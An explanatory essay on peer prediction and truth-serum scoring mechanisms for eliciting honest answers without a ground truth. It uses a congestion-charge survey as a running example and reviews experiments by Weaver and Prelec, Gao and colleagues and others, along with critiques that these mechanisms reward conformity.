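Residents may want to say more than "fair" or "unfair". The correlated agreement mechanism, which Victor Shnayder and colleagues published in 2016, extends the idea to any number of answers. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. For every pair of answers, the council calculates how often two people give that pair on the same question, then subtracts how often the pair would occur if their answers were unrelated. Any pair with a positive result counts as agreement, even if the two answers differ.

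For example, suppose people can also answer "fair with exemptions for low earners". In one possible city, 40 per cent say "fair", 40 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent say "unfair". In the other, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. If the two cities are equally likely, the differences are:

| | Fair | Fair with exemptions | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | +0.0100 | +0.0050 | −0.0150 |
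| Fair with exemptions | +0.0050 | +0.0025 | −0.0075 |
| Unfair | −0.0150 | −0.0075 | +0.0225 |

"Fair" and "fair with exemptions" go together more often than chance, so the mechanism treats them as the same answer. If everybody merges the two, they score as well as they would by answering honestly. Honesty still beats answering blindly, which scores zero. The council must know how much each pair's frequency differs from chance, or estimate it accurately from many answers, though the scoring uses only the sign of each difference.

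An honest person's expected score is the sum of the positive entries in the table, here 0.045. In the example with two answers, "both fair" occurs 10 per cent of the time instead of 9, and "both unfair" 50 per cent instead of 49, and these differences add up to the 0.02 calculated earlier. Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck, whose framework shortened Prelec's proof, interpret such sums as a form of mutual information, so here too nobody can raise them by garbling their own answers. For example, if Anna and Ben each replace half of their opinions with random answers that have the same 30 per cent chance of being "fair", the score falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

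This also explains why blind agreement scores so well under Miller and colleagues' original rule. A forecaster who knew only the prior would score −0.611 on average when predicting Ben's answer. Also knowing Anna's honest answer improves the score by only 0.001, which is the Shannon mutual information between their opinions. The rest of Anna's score depends on how predictable Ben is. When everybody says "unfair", Ben becomes completely predictable, so her score rises even though her answer gives no information. The multi-question mechanisms subtract the part of the score that comes from Ben's predictability and reward only the information.

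This information is about Ben's answers, so if Anna and Ben read the same misleading article about the charge, their answers will be more closely related and their scores will rise.

### When people don't care about the average

Under all of these mechanisms, honesty earns the highest score on average, but that is enough to motivate honesty only if people value every extra point equally. Zhang and colleagues point out that students care about their letter grade and employers often pay a bonus only for scores above some threshold.

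Their example is the peer truth serum, a relative of the rule from the last section that gives a higher score for matching on an unexpected answer. When Anna and Ben match, the score is 1 divided by the answer's known frequency. If 30 per cent of people say "fair", a match on "fair" scores 3.33 and a match on "unfair" scores 1.43. An honest resident scores 1.05 on average, and one who always says "fair" scores 1.00. But the honest resident scores 3.33 only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the other. If the council gave a bonus for any score above 3, always saying "fair" would triple a resident's chance of getting it.

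Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance. For any score threshold, an honest person must be at least as likely to reach it as someone using any other strategy, as long as the others are honest. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers a higher score. They find that no existing mechanism has this property without strong assumptions about how opinions are related.

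The council can easily fix this by turning each score into a probability of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues had already suggested for people who dislike risk. Everybody then wants the highest probability of winning, which honesty provides. But the lottery adds a lot of noise. If the council applied it to a single multi-question score in the congestion example, which can be −1, 0 or 1, an honest resident would win 51 per cent of the time and one who answered blindly would win 50 per cent.

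Zhang and colleagues measure this loss using sensitivity, which is how quickly the expected score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. They cite a proof that sensitivity corresponds exactly to how well scores track the quality of the answers, the property that Burrell and Schoenebeck tested on peer grading. Splitting the questions into batches, running a lottery for each and averaging the results recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

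Their own mechanism, enforced agreement, does better when there are only two answers. The council decides in advance how many times each answer must appear in everyone's record, say ten each out of twenty. If Anna says "unfair" fourteen times, the council changes four of those answers, chosen at random, to "fair", and then pays her for simple agreement with Ben. Giving the popular answer more often no longer helps, because the council changes the extra ones. In most of the two-answer settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, this was the most sensitive of the mechanisms with the stronger guarantee, even with an equal split and no knowledge of the prior. It still requires that people be more likely to expect an answer from others if they hold it themselves. With three or more answers, the stronger guarantee fails.

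Even without a lottery, scores can be very noisy when opinions are weakly related. If the scores of an honest resident and a blind one differ by 0.02 points on average, telling them apart would take well over a thousand similar questions, too many for a citizens' panel.

### Markets that settle themselves

In the mechanisms so far, everyone answers without seeing what others have said. That prevents copying, but it also keeps people from building on each other's information. Miller and colleagues described a version in which people answer in turn, and the council scores each answer against the next person's. The last person has nobody to be scored against and so has no reason to be honest. The second-to-last person then can't rely on the last one, and the incentive to be honest can disappear for each earlier person in turn, back to the first. Miller and colleagues solved this by having the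 last few people answer simultaneously and scoring them against one another.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed another solution, based on prediction markets. In an ordinary prediction market, traders bet on an event and somebody pays them once the outcome is known. Here, later forecasts settle the earlier bets. Suppose the question is whether the charge caused traffic to fall, which nobody can observe directly:

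1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The final forecast stands in for the truth. Each earlier trader receives a payment for moving the forecast closer to it, or pays for moving it away.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee.

If Anna moves the market's forecast from 50 to 60 per cent and the market closes at 70, she earns 0.7 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.06. If it closes at 40, she loses about 0.06.

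Scoring Anna against the very next trader, Clara, would give her a reason to misreport. If Clara can see Anna's forecast, Anna may want to exaggerate it to pull Clara towards certainty. Under the logarithmic rule, Anna scores −0.67 if both forecast 60 per cent, but −0.43 if she forecasts 90 per cent and Clara 85, even though the second pair agrees less closely. If Clara can't see Anna's forecast, Anna has a reason to shade it towards the common prior, because Clara lacks her information. Srinivasan and colleagues show that both problems fade when enough traders with independent information come between Anna and the end of the market, because their information outweighs her influence on the final forecast.

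The number of traders needed depends on how much each one knows. If the market were forecasting whether support for the charge is 20 or 40 per cent, and each trader knew only their own opinion, about 160 traders after Anna would be enough to guarantee strict honesty under Srinivasan and colleagues' formula. The council doesn't need to know the traders' prior, but it does need some idea of how much they know to choose this number. The traders must also share a prior, be fully rational and hold information that is independent given the true answer.

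Uninformative equilibria remain here too. If every trader repeats the opening forecast, a trader who alone changed it would expect to lose money, but those who repeat it earn nothing. This is an improvement on Miller and colleagues' rule, under which people earn more by agreeing blindly than by answering honestly.

Lehmann considers the name misleading, because all trades go through the organiser's formula and the mechanism is closer to sequential peer prediction than to a market. He is also sceptical of letting a conventional prediction market settle on its own final price, which he compares to a bubble with no underlying value. The organisers of one market on whether scientific studies would replicate settled it this way when the replications took too long. The market predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but Lehmann doesn't count it as evidence that self-settling markets work,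 because its traders had expected real results to settle their bets.

The assumptions are hard to interpret for a question about fairness. Traders would need to agree beforehand on how likely the charge is to be fair, and on how likely a resident would be to call it fair if it were. People who disagree about the charge often disagree about these probabilities too, for instance because one of them thinks motorists' opinions should count for less. Without such agreement, a trader can't tell what to infer from the earlier forecasts, and it is unclear why the final forecast should stand in for the truth.

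## How well do these scores work on real people?

The theory assumes that respondents share a prior, want the highest expected score and trust one another to be honest, but most survey respondents have never heard of a scoring rule. Some researchers have tested whether the scores make ordinary people more honest, and others whether comparing people's answers can find the truth or the people who know it.

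### Honesty about things that don't exist

Researchers can only catch false answers if they know the true ones, so Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were made up. Anyone who claimed to know an invented item was lying, careless or mistaken. The truth serum's formula did not use information about which items were invented.

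In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses went through 72 items. Weaver and Prelec told some of them that a new scoring method rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that the journal *Science* had published it. The top-scoring third of this group would each earn $25. The people who weren't told this entered a lottery with the same odds and prize. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The second experiment, with 117 students online and 60 items, raised this bonus to 25 cents. It also paid people in the serum groups item by item and showed them, after each answer, how much each possible answer was worth.

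| Share of items people claimed to know | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay and bonus for claims | Truth serum | Truth serum and bonus for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Experiment 1, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Experiment 2, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The bonus more than doubled false claims without the serum but made almost no difference with it. People under the serum claimed fewer invented items than people on ordinary pay. They claimed nearly as many real items, so they weren't just saying "no" more often. They also took longer over the first questionnaire, 7 minutes 23 seconds against 6 minutes 28 seconds.

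Some people in the serum group still made false claims. In the second experiment, 54 per cent of the group said they knew the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43 per cent said they knew the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Neither exists, but both sound real, and Weaver and Prelec think many people sincerely believed they had heard of them. The serum rewards people for saying what they think, so it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

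In the group with the serum and no bonus, a person's total score over 60 items had a correlation of 0.69 with how well he or she told real items from invented ones. The scores also worked in small samples, since people lost points on average for claiming to recognise an invented item at every sample size from ten respondents upwards.

### The score or the promise of a score

People in the serum groups had read that honesty would earn them more, and reading this may have been enough to change their answers. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. He compares it with an old trick in psychology, in which researchers wire people to a machine and tell them, falsely, that it detects lies.

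The serum's promise that honest answers score best is true only if other people are honest too, and it would have been false for one group in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment. People in that group had the bonus and had heard nothing about the serum. When Weaver and Prelec calculated their scores, claiming to know an invented item scored +0.23 on average and denying it scored +0.08. In the group with the serum alone, claiming scored −0.99 and denying scored +0.34. The promise seems to have helped make itself true, because people who believed it answered honestly, and honest answers then scored well.

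Weaver and Prelec left out the promise in their third experiment, telling the 27 participants nothing about honesty or how the payments worked. Participants answered the 60 items and saw after each one what the answers paid. Overall, they claimed 19 per cent of the invented items, compared with 24 per cent for people on ordinary pay and 13 per cent for the serum group in the second experiment. But they improved as they went along, and on the last fifteen items they claimed no more invented items than the serum group did.

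So people can learn from the payments alone. However, the payments came from a table fixed in advance from the scores of the earlier serum group, which had been largely honest. The 27 people only had to learn what the table rewarded, whereas an unexplained serum would require them to reach a truthful equilibrium among themselves. A much larger online study by Frank and colleagues (2017), which Lehmann reviews, asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls and paid them more for heads and high numbers. Announcing the truth serum reduced the exaggeration, and showing people their scores as they went added little. There is much stronger evidence that people become more honest when told the serum rewards honesty than that the scores themselves make them more honest.

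In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. One group received a link to Prelec's original paper on the Bayesian truth serum and an assurance that the method rewards truthful answers. The replies were anonymous, so the rewards went to charities on the respondents' behalf. That group admitted to more, as Gao, Mao and colleagues note in *Trick or Treat*. More admissions probably mean more honesty, since few people would falsely admit to misconduct, but John and her colleagues had no record of what the respondents had actually done.

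Weaver and Prelec's last experiment had a better check. They asked 114 people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. When the majority's decision was binding, 44 per cent voted in favour, compared with 76 per cent when it was hypothetical and 47 per cent when it was hypothetical but came with the truth serum. This suggests the serum removed people's tendency to be more generous with imaginary money, but with only about 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a remaining bias of ten percentage points. An earlier study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee (2010) found that the serum only partly removed the bias. According to Lehmann, 40 per cent supported real donations, 81 per cent hypothetical ones, and 66 per cent hypothetical ones with the serum. Warning people about the bias worked just as well as the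 serum.

### Opinions on torture and free will

Recognising a film is very different from judging whether a congestion charge is fair. Schoenegger and Verheyen tested questions closer to value judgments in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the design before anyone collected data. They asked 706 people in Britain how far they agreed with seven statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. The topics included whether torture is morally permissible, when people are morally responsible, and whether determinism is true.

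An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the serum changed the answers to four of the seven statements. The new one compared four groups:

- One group received ordinary pay.
- Another read the truth serum's promise and could win an extra £1 by scoring in the top third.
- Another could win the same £1 for an unexplained "quality score".
- The last group predicted other people's answers while giving their own, as the serum requires, but had no bonus.

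The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary-pay group on any statement. The difference on one statement came very close to significance, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. The gap on torture was the second smallest of the seven. The extra money alone had no significant effect either, but the prediction task alone shifted the answers to one statement.

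Schoenegger and Verheyen designed the study to detect a small effect, and they leave open the possibility of a smaller one. Their groups separate the effect of the serum from the effects of the extra money and the prediction task. They don't separate the effect of the score from that of the promise, because nobody saw a score before finishing. The study therefore tested only the promise, which didn't significantly change people's answers. A significant change would also have been hard to interpret. Nobody knows what the respondents think about torture, so a shift in the answers wouldn't show which group was honest. Perhaps both were, since few people have a reason to lie to an anonymous survey about determinism.

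### Players who know the rules

Gao and colleagues tested peer prediction the other way round. They told people exactly what each combination of answers would pay and said nothing to suggest that honesty was the best choice. They dressed the mechanism up as a Halloween story:

1. A group of children visits one of two houses, with equal probability. At one house 20 per cent of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears. At the other, 70 per cent are M&M's.
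2. Each child secretly receives one sweet.
3. A clown asks every child which kind it was, and pays each one according to his or her claim and the claims of the others.

The players were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing 20 or 30 rounds in the same group of three or four. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the claims in earlier rounds.

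Under the first payment rule, honest reporting was an equilibrium that paid each player $0.91 a round on average, but each received $1.50 if everybody claimed M&M's regardless of the candy they got. The share of games in which everybody did so rose from 8 per cent at the start to about 46 per cent at the end, while about 5 per cent ended in the truthful equilibrium. Gao and colleagues then made the payment the same whether everybody claimed M&M's or everybody claimed gummy bears, hoping that players would not know which to choose. By the end, 36 per cent of the games had settled on gummy bears. Gummy bears were the slightly more likely candy, at 55 per cent, and players said afterwards that they had chosen them for that reason.

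Two other rules, for groups of four, made blind agreement unprofitable or no longer an equilibrium. Players mostly stopped agreeing blindly but did not become honest. More than half of those under the more complicated rule answered almost at random, and no game under either rule reached the truthful equilibrium. People were more honest when Gao and colleagues paid them a flat $0.90 a round and had them play alone. Two thirds of them then told the truth in every round.

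The set-up favoured the flat fee. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, the instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable, and 20 rounds gave the players time to learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do better when an honest answer takes work. An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022), which Lehmann reviews, gives this some support. People had to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from it. Those who bet on what other people would answer did more of these tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who were paid for a correct guess. The researchers had explained the payments in full, so the difference can't be due to people being told that a formula could detect the truth.

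### The surprisingly popular answer

Most people in a group can answer honestly and still be wrong. Suppose 65 per cent of a crowd say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. But if the crowd also predicted, on average, that 75 per cent would say yes, then the correct answer, "no", is the "surprisingly popular" one, because it got 35 per cent of the vote against a predicted 25.

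The reasoning is close to that of the truth serum. Philadelphia is large and famous, so many people would guess yes even if it weren't the capital. Say that 90 per cent would answer yes if it were the capital and 65 per cent if it weren't, and that everybody knows this. People who think it is the capital might predict a yes vote of 78 per cent, and people who think it isn't might predict 70, for an average of about 75. As long as anybody has any doubt, the average prediction must fall between 65 and 90. The actual yes vote is 65 per cent, because Philadelphia isn't the capital, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. By the same reasoning, the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted, even when most people get the question wrong.

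Prelec explained in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. Most people know that Philadelphia is big. A few also know about Harrisburg and know that others don't. A majority vote counts the widely shared evidence many times over, and subtracting the prediction removes it.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the auction prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News, and 24.2 per cent fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence.

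These were hard questions. Liu, Wang and Chen reused the data in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2020) and reported how often the majority was right. It was right on 58, 74 and 76 per cent of questions in three sets of 50 about state capitals, and on between 61 and 72 per cent in the four sets covering the other subjects. On average, the majority got 33 questions in 100 wrong, so the method, which cuts errors by 21.3 per cent, would still get about 26 wrong. The 21.3 per cent is a pooled figure and could hide large differences between subjects.

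In the art questions, which look most like value judgments, people estimated which price range an artwork fell into, and the market had already set the price. These results can't show that the method works for judging whether a painting is good. Prelec and colleagues nevertheless propose using it for panel decisions about artistic or scientific merit, and for legal disputes.

The method does worse when nobody in the crowd has special knowledge. A minority can know a state capital for certain, but nobody knows in advance who will win a football game. In 2018 Lee and colleagues used the method to predict the results of American football games. Lehmann reports that, once the researchers had corrected their published figures, its predictions were slightly worse than those of media experts, even when they came from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Rutchick and colleagues repeated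 the study in 2020 and found much the same.

### Finding the better forecasters

The surprisingly popular answer picks an answer. Picking out the people who are usually right is a separate task, and Liu and colleagues' surrogate scoring rules are meant for it. They build on the rule by Liu and Chen mentioned earlier, and work roughly as follows:

1. Many forecasters state probabilities for many similar yes-or-no questions.
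2. To score one forecaster, the organiser takes another forecaster's report on the same question, turned into a yes or a no, as a stand-in for the answer.
3. The organiser estimates how often such stand-ins are wrong. This takes three numbers: how often one randomly chosen forecaster says yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. These give three equations for three unknowns, namely how often the answer really is yes and how often a stand-in is wrong in each direction.
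4. The organiser corrects the score for those errors.

Suppose a stand-in answer is wrong 20 per cent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, and a forecaster gives 90 per cent to an event that then happens. Under a quadratic rule that gives a score of 1 minus the squared error, her true score is 0.99. It would have been 0.19 if the event hadn't happened. Her corrected score is (0.8 × 0.99 − 0.2 × 0.19)/0.6, or 1.26, if the stand-in is yes, and (0.8 × 0.19 − 0.2 × 0.99)/0.6, or −0.08, if it is no. Since the stand-in is right 80 per cent of the time, her corrected score averages 0.8 × 1.26 − 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.99. The organiser can therefore calculate a score that equals her true score on average without knowing what happened.

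The correction depends on forecasters making independent errors, given the true answer. The organiser must also know whether more than half of the events happen, because the equations hold equally well for honest forecasts and for the same forecasts with every answer reversed.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 14 existing data sets and compared the results with the forecasters' real scores. The correlation with the Brier score was above 0.8 on nine of them. The next best method, which scores people against a version of the average forecast, reached that level on at most six. The peer truth serum and the correlated agreement mechanism did not reach it on any, though Liu and colleagues point out that those two had other purposes.

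Seven of the 14 data sets came from forecasting tournaments on subjects such as geopolitics, where the majority was right on 86 to 96 per cent of the questions. When a crowd is that reliable, agreeing with it is nearly the same as being right, so it is easy to measure accuracy by comparing forecasters with one another. The other seven were Prelec and colleagues' quizzes, where the crowd was much less accurate. In all 14, people had made their forecasts before Liu and colleagues scored them, so the results show how well the scores measure accuracy, but not how people would behave if their pay depended on the scores.

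Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock introduced reciprocal scoring in 2021. It asks people to predict another skilled group's forecast. In its basic form, two groups separately forecast the same thing, and each earns more the closer its median is to the other's. Separate groups have a harder time arranging to copy an obvious answer, and the best way to predict a careful group's forecast may be to forecast carefully.

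In one of two studies by Karger and colleagues that Lehmann describes, 1,284 people recruited online worked on ten forecasting tasks. Some were paid a flat fee, some were scored against the real outcomes, and some were scored on how well they predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Both scored groups were significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from each other. People predicting the superforecasters' forecasts spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people predicting the outcomes.

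In the other study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and each team tried to match the other's estimates. The estimates were fairly similar, but nobody could check them against the truth.

The first study is the most encouraging evidence that people will work as hard to match a good judge as to match reality. But the participants knew that the judges, who were superforecasters, were good, and that reputation came from questions with answers. Lehmann adds that the design differs from the basic idea, in which two equal groups predict each other. It is unclear whether two groups of ordinary citizens would do as well. It is also unclear who would replace the superforecasters on a question of fairness.

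The evidence for self-settling markets, in which traders bet on the closing price, is weaker still. Lehmann describes two studies. In one, by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), these markets estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did, but few participants passed a check on whether they understood the rules. In the other, by Slamka and colleagues (2012) with 78 people, the self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

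### From state capitals to the morality of abortion

Every result about accuracy came from questions with known answers. The researchers took the answers from sources such as an atlas, auction records or election outcomes, kept them out of the scoring, and compared them with the method's results afterwards. This is a sensible way to test a method that works without an answer key, and it gives some reason to trust the method on similar questions that nobody can check yet. The effect of a policy on deaths is a plausible example, because it is the same general kind of fact.

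The economist Robin Hanson went much further in *Surprising Popularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias from the week Prelec and colleagues' paper came out. He observed that because the mechanism needs no known answer, people could use it on almost any subject, such as whether abortion is moral, whether God exists and where space aliens might be.

Anyone can run the procedure on such topics. In the congestion charge example, 40 per cent of residents thought the charge fair, but they had collectively predicted about 30 per cent. "Fair" was therefore the surprisingly popular answer, although most residents said the opposite. By the same reasoning as for Philadelphia, support is at the higher of its two possible levels. To conclude that the charge is fair, the council would also have to assume that more people would call it fair if it were fair than if it were not. A researcher can test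 the equivalent assumption about state capitals by looking up the answers and seeing how people voted, but there are no answers to look up for fairness, so a method that was wrong about every moral question would produce results that looked just as good as those of one that was always right.

A reader's comment beneath Hanson's post shows how the scoring could go wrong even on a matter of fact. Suppose a survey asks whether homeopathy cures cancer. One person in ten believes it does and correctly predicts that 10 per cent will say yes. Everyone else predicts 3 per cent. The average prediction is 3.7 per cent, well below the actual 10 per cent, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. But the believers only know better than others how many believers there are. Doctors can correct this mistake with evidence about cancer. If the question were whether abortion is wrong, a committed minority that others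 underestimate would win in the same way, and no comparable evidence would expose the error.

Hanson himself thought the method had a serious weakness. It produces true answers only if looking for the truth is the easiest way for people to coordinate their answers. Somebody who had learned from legal history that the usual reference books name the wrong capital would still score best by giving the usual answer. Hanson expected the method to succeed as a source of standard answers that people could repeat without looking foolish. He thought people who want true answers, even unpopular ones, would need something closer to a prediction market, but an ordinary prediction market on the morality of abortion would have no outcome to pay out on.

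## Do these mechanisms merely reward conformity?

Hanson expected people to settle on standard answers regardless of what they knew. People who object that these scores reward conformity may mean at least three different things. The scores may favour the answer that most people give. They may favour what everybody knows over what only a few people know. Or they may favour a cheap cue that everybody can see, such as the tone of the press coverage, over a careful look at who would pay the congestion charge and who would breathe cleaner air. A mechanism can avoid one of these faults and still have the others.

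### The answer most people give

Paying people simply for agreeing does favour the majority, as the example of the outnumbered supporter showed. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, claims that comparing answers with predictions "removes all bias in favor of consensus". He is right under the serum's assumptions, because the supporter still expects a higher score for saying "fair". The same holds for Miller and colleagues' peer prediction and the many-question score under their assumptions.

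The predictions provide information that no count of votes can. Prelec and colleagues show this with simplified versions of the Philadelphia question and a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
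| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A rule that uses only votes and confidence must give the same verdict on both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. The predictions differ because people know that 95 per cent would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 17 per cent would vote yes if Columbia were not the capital.

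The same correction appeared when gallery professionals guessed the prices of artworks. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. All of them knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote overcounts this kind of shared evidence. The surprisingly popular method required only about a quarter of the votes, instead of half, to judge a work's price high.

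All this depends on people making informative predictions. Prelec and colleagues expect some respondents to find the task too hard and guess 50:50, which they consider harmless because it only moves the result closer to the majority opinion. But if everybody guesses 50:50, the serum rewards being in the majority. For example, if 40 per cent of residents think the congestion charge fair, supporters score ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, and opponents score +0.18. In the general-knowledge study, the average prediction was between 40 and 60 per cent on 81 per cent of the questions, compared with 22 per cent in the other studies, so the method had little room to overturn a majority. It cut errors by 14 per cent in that study, compared with 48 per cent on state capitals.

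*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) gives a reason to expect weak predictions. Even in experiments where everybody knows how the information is distributed, people without training in Bayesian calculation often act as if they don't know this. Voters have much less information when they guess how a city divides over a new charge.

### Woodcocks and birds

In the ESP game, which von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players see the same image and score when they type the same word for it. The game has collected labels for more than a hundred million images. But a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner may never have heard of one.

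Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, conclude that common knowledge is what such a payment for agreement, known as output agreement, can reliably collect. Common knowledge here means what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. They prove that for any question and any distribution of information between two players, there is a strict equilibrium in which both give the answer that their common knowledge supports. Both can work out that answer, and a player who departs from it while the other doesn't ends up further from her partner's answer and earns less.

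An answer based on common knowledge can be true but vague. Someone who knows it is 2 August can truthfully say "August" or "summer", and "summer" is the safer answer if her partner knows only the season. When the only choices are "fair" and "unfair", there is no vaguer answer, so players who ignore their private knowledge may give the answer they believe is wrong.

Waggoner and Chen's example, which fits the traffic question, shows how badly this can go. Suppose the chances beforehand are 40 per cent that traffic did not fall, 35 per cent that it fell slightly and 25 per cent that it fell a lot. Anna's data show whether it fell, but not by how much. Ben can tell only whether it fell a lot. Each earns a euro if their answers to "Did traffic fall?" match.

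1. If Ben has noticed nothing, he thinks there is a 53 per cent chance that traffic did not fall, so his honest answer is "no".
2. If Anna knows that traffic fell, she thinks there is a 58 per cent chance that the fall was slight and Ben missed it. She expects him to say "no", so she says "no" too.
3. Anna now says "no" whatever her data show. Ben can work this out, so he says "no" even when the streets are visibly empty.

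After a large fall, both of them know that traffic fell and both deny it. They would have done better to ignore their evidence and report a fall, since the chance of one was initially 60 per cent. Waggoner and Chen prove that this kind of reasoning does lead to the answer that common knowledge supports if the council instead asks each of them for a probability and pays more the closer the two numbers are. Here both would say 60 per cent, so Anna's data would still go unused.

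Peer prediction would remove Anna's reason to hide what she knows. A council that knew the three probabilities would turn her "yes" into a forecast that Ben has a 58 per cent chance of saying "no", which is exactly what she believes.

But Waggoner and Chen's result about strict honesty, mentioned at the start, also means that no mechanism can guarantee more than common knowledge without some restriction on who may know what. The proof uses a case in which one person knows far more than the rest. Suppose only Anna has read the transport study, and nobody else has any information about the charge. The others give the same answers whether the study supports the charge or condemns it. Anna's payment depends only on the answers, so whichever answer pays her best in one case also pays her best in the other. No formula can therefore make "fair" strictly better for her after a favourable study and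 "unfair" strictly better after a damning one.

The truth serum and peer prediction avoid this result by assuming that Anna's opinion changes what she expects other people to say. This assumption is reasonable when others have seen part of what she has seen, but becomes less so the more of her knowledge is private.

### The cheap shared cue

People can also coordinate on information of very little value. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, but a student can see its length, layout and some of its grammatical mistakes at a glance. Restaurant reviewers can likewise judge the decor without ordering food.

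The best guarantee for the many-question score was that no equilibrium pays more than honesty. Gao and colleagues point out that such guarantees assume each person has only one piece of information about each question. If people have two, the guarantee fails, because a mechanism designed without knowing how people's information is distributed can't distinguish the intended answers from any others that fit together in the right way. Suppose people could honestly report either of two kinds of information in equilibrium, and one kind pays everybody at least as well as the other. The better-paid kind could be what people learn from a glance, and then everybody would prefer to glance, since it pays at least as well and takes less effort.

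This proves that every such mechanism fails in some situation, but not that the situation is common. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020) suggests that it may be, because people's impressions of superficial features agree more closely than their careful judgments do. Student graders don't have to choose the same feature, since combining several superficial features also leads to similar grades. The paper concludes that when nobody's answer depends on careful judgment, "agents can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy".

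The proof covers mechanisms that don't need to know the prior and that work for any group of three or more people. These include the robust truth serum and the many-question score, but not Prelec's original serum or Miller and colleagues' method.

The original serum has the same weakness. Suppose the press coverage of a measure leans one way or the other with equal probability, and each resident reads its lean correctly 80 per cent of the time. The merits also point one way or the other, and a resident who studies them gets them right 60 per cent of the time. The average information score is 0.13 if everybody reports their reading of the coverage and 0.02 if everybody reports their view of the merits. The reward for following the coverage disappears only when its lean is so plain that everybody reads it identically, because everybody then predicts the answers exactly and scores zero.

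Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that organisers could make it harder for people to coordinate by putting respondents in isolated rooms, phrasing questions in unusual ways, or asking random people at random times to answer quickly. The first two might help, but quick answers could make the problem worse because a hurried person only has time for a glance.

### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues compare two ways of rewarding students for grading essays when the teacher can mark some of the essays herself. Both reward students for matching the teacher on the grades she checks. For the other grades, one uses peer prediction and the other gives a fixed reward. They prove that peer prediction needs at least as many checks as the fixed reward to make honest effort the equilibrium with the highest rewards, even though it uses more information. The result holds for all the mechanisms they knew of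 that work without the prior, with a mild condition on the scoring rule for those that collect predictions.

Suppose a careful grade matches the teacher's mark 80 per cent of the time, and a grade given at a glance matches it 60 per cent of the time. A match earns the student 10 points, and careful reading takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point. Careful reading then raises the expected reward for a checked grade by 2 points. If unchecked grades earn a fixed number of points, the teacher must check at least half of the grades to make the effort worthwhile.

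Now suppose students also earn 10 points for matching one another on unchecked grades. If they all glance and see the same thing, they always match, while two careful readers match only 68 per cent of the time. The teacher must check more than 80 per cent of the grades before students do better by reading carefully than by glancing together. With a prize of 50 points, the teacher must check 10 per cent if unchecked grades earn a fixed reward, but 65 per cent if they are rewarded for matching, because the larger prize also increases the reward for glancing together.

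Gao and colleagues add that a system with spot checks and fixed pay worked well over three years in a large class. But it is hard to see who could do the teacher's job when the question is whether a congestion charge is fair. A trusted evaluator may be imprecise but must not be biased, and residents who disagree about the charge would probably disagree about who is unbiased. If everybody accepted a council's evaluators, the council would already have a kind of answer key.

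The table shows how the mechanisms fare on all three charges, assuming that their designers' other assumptions hold.

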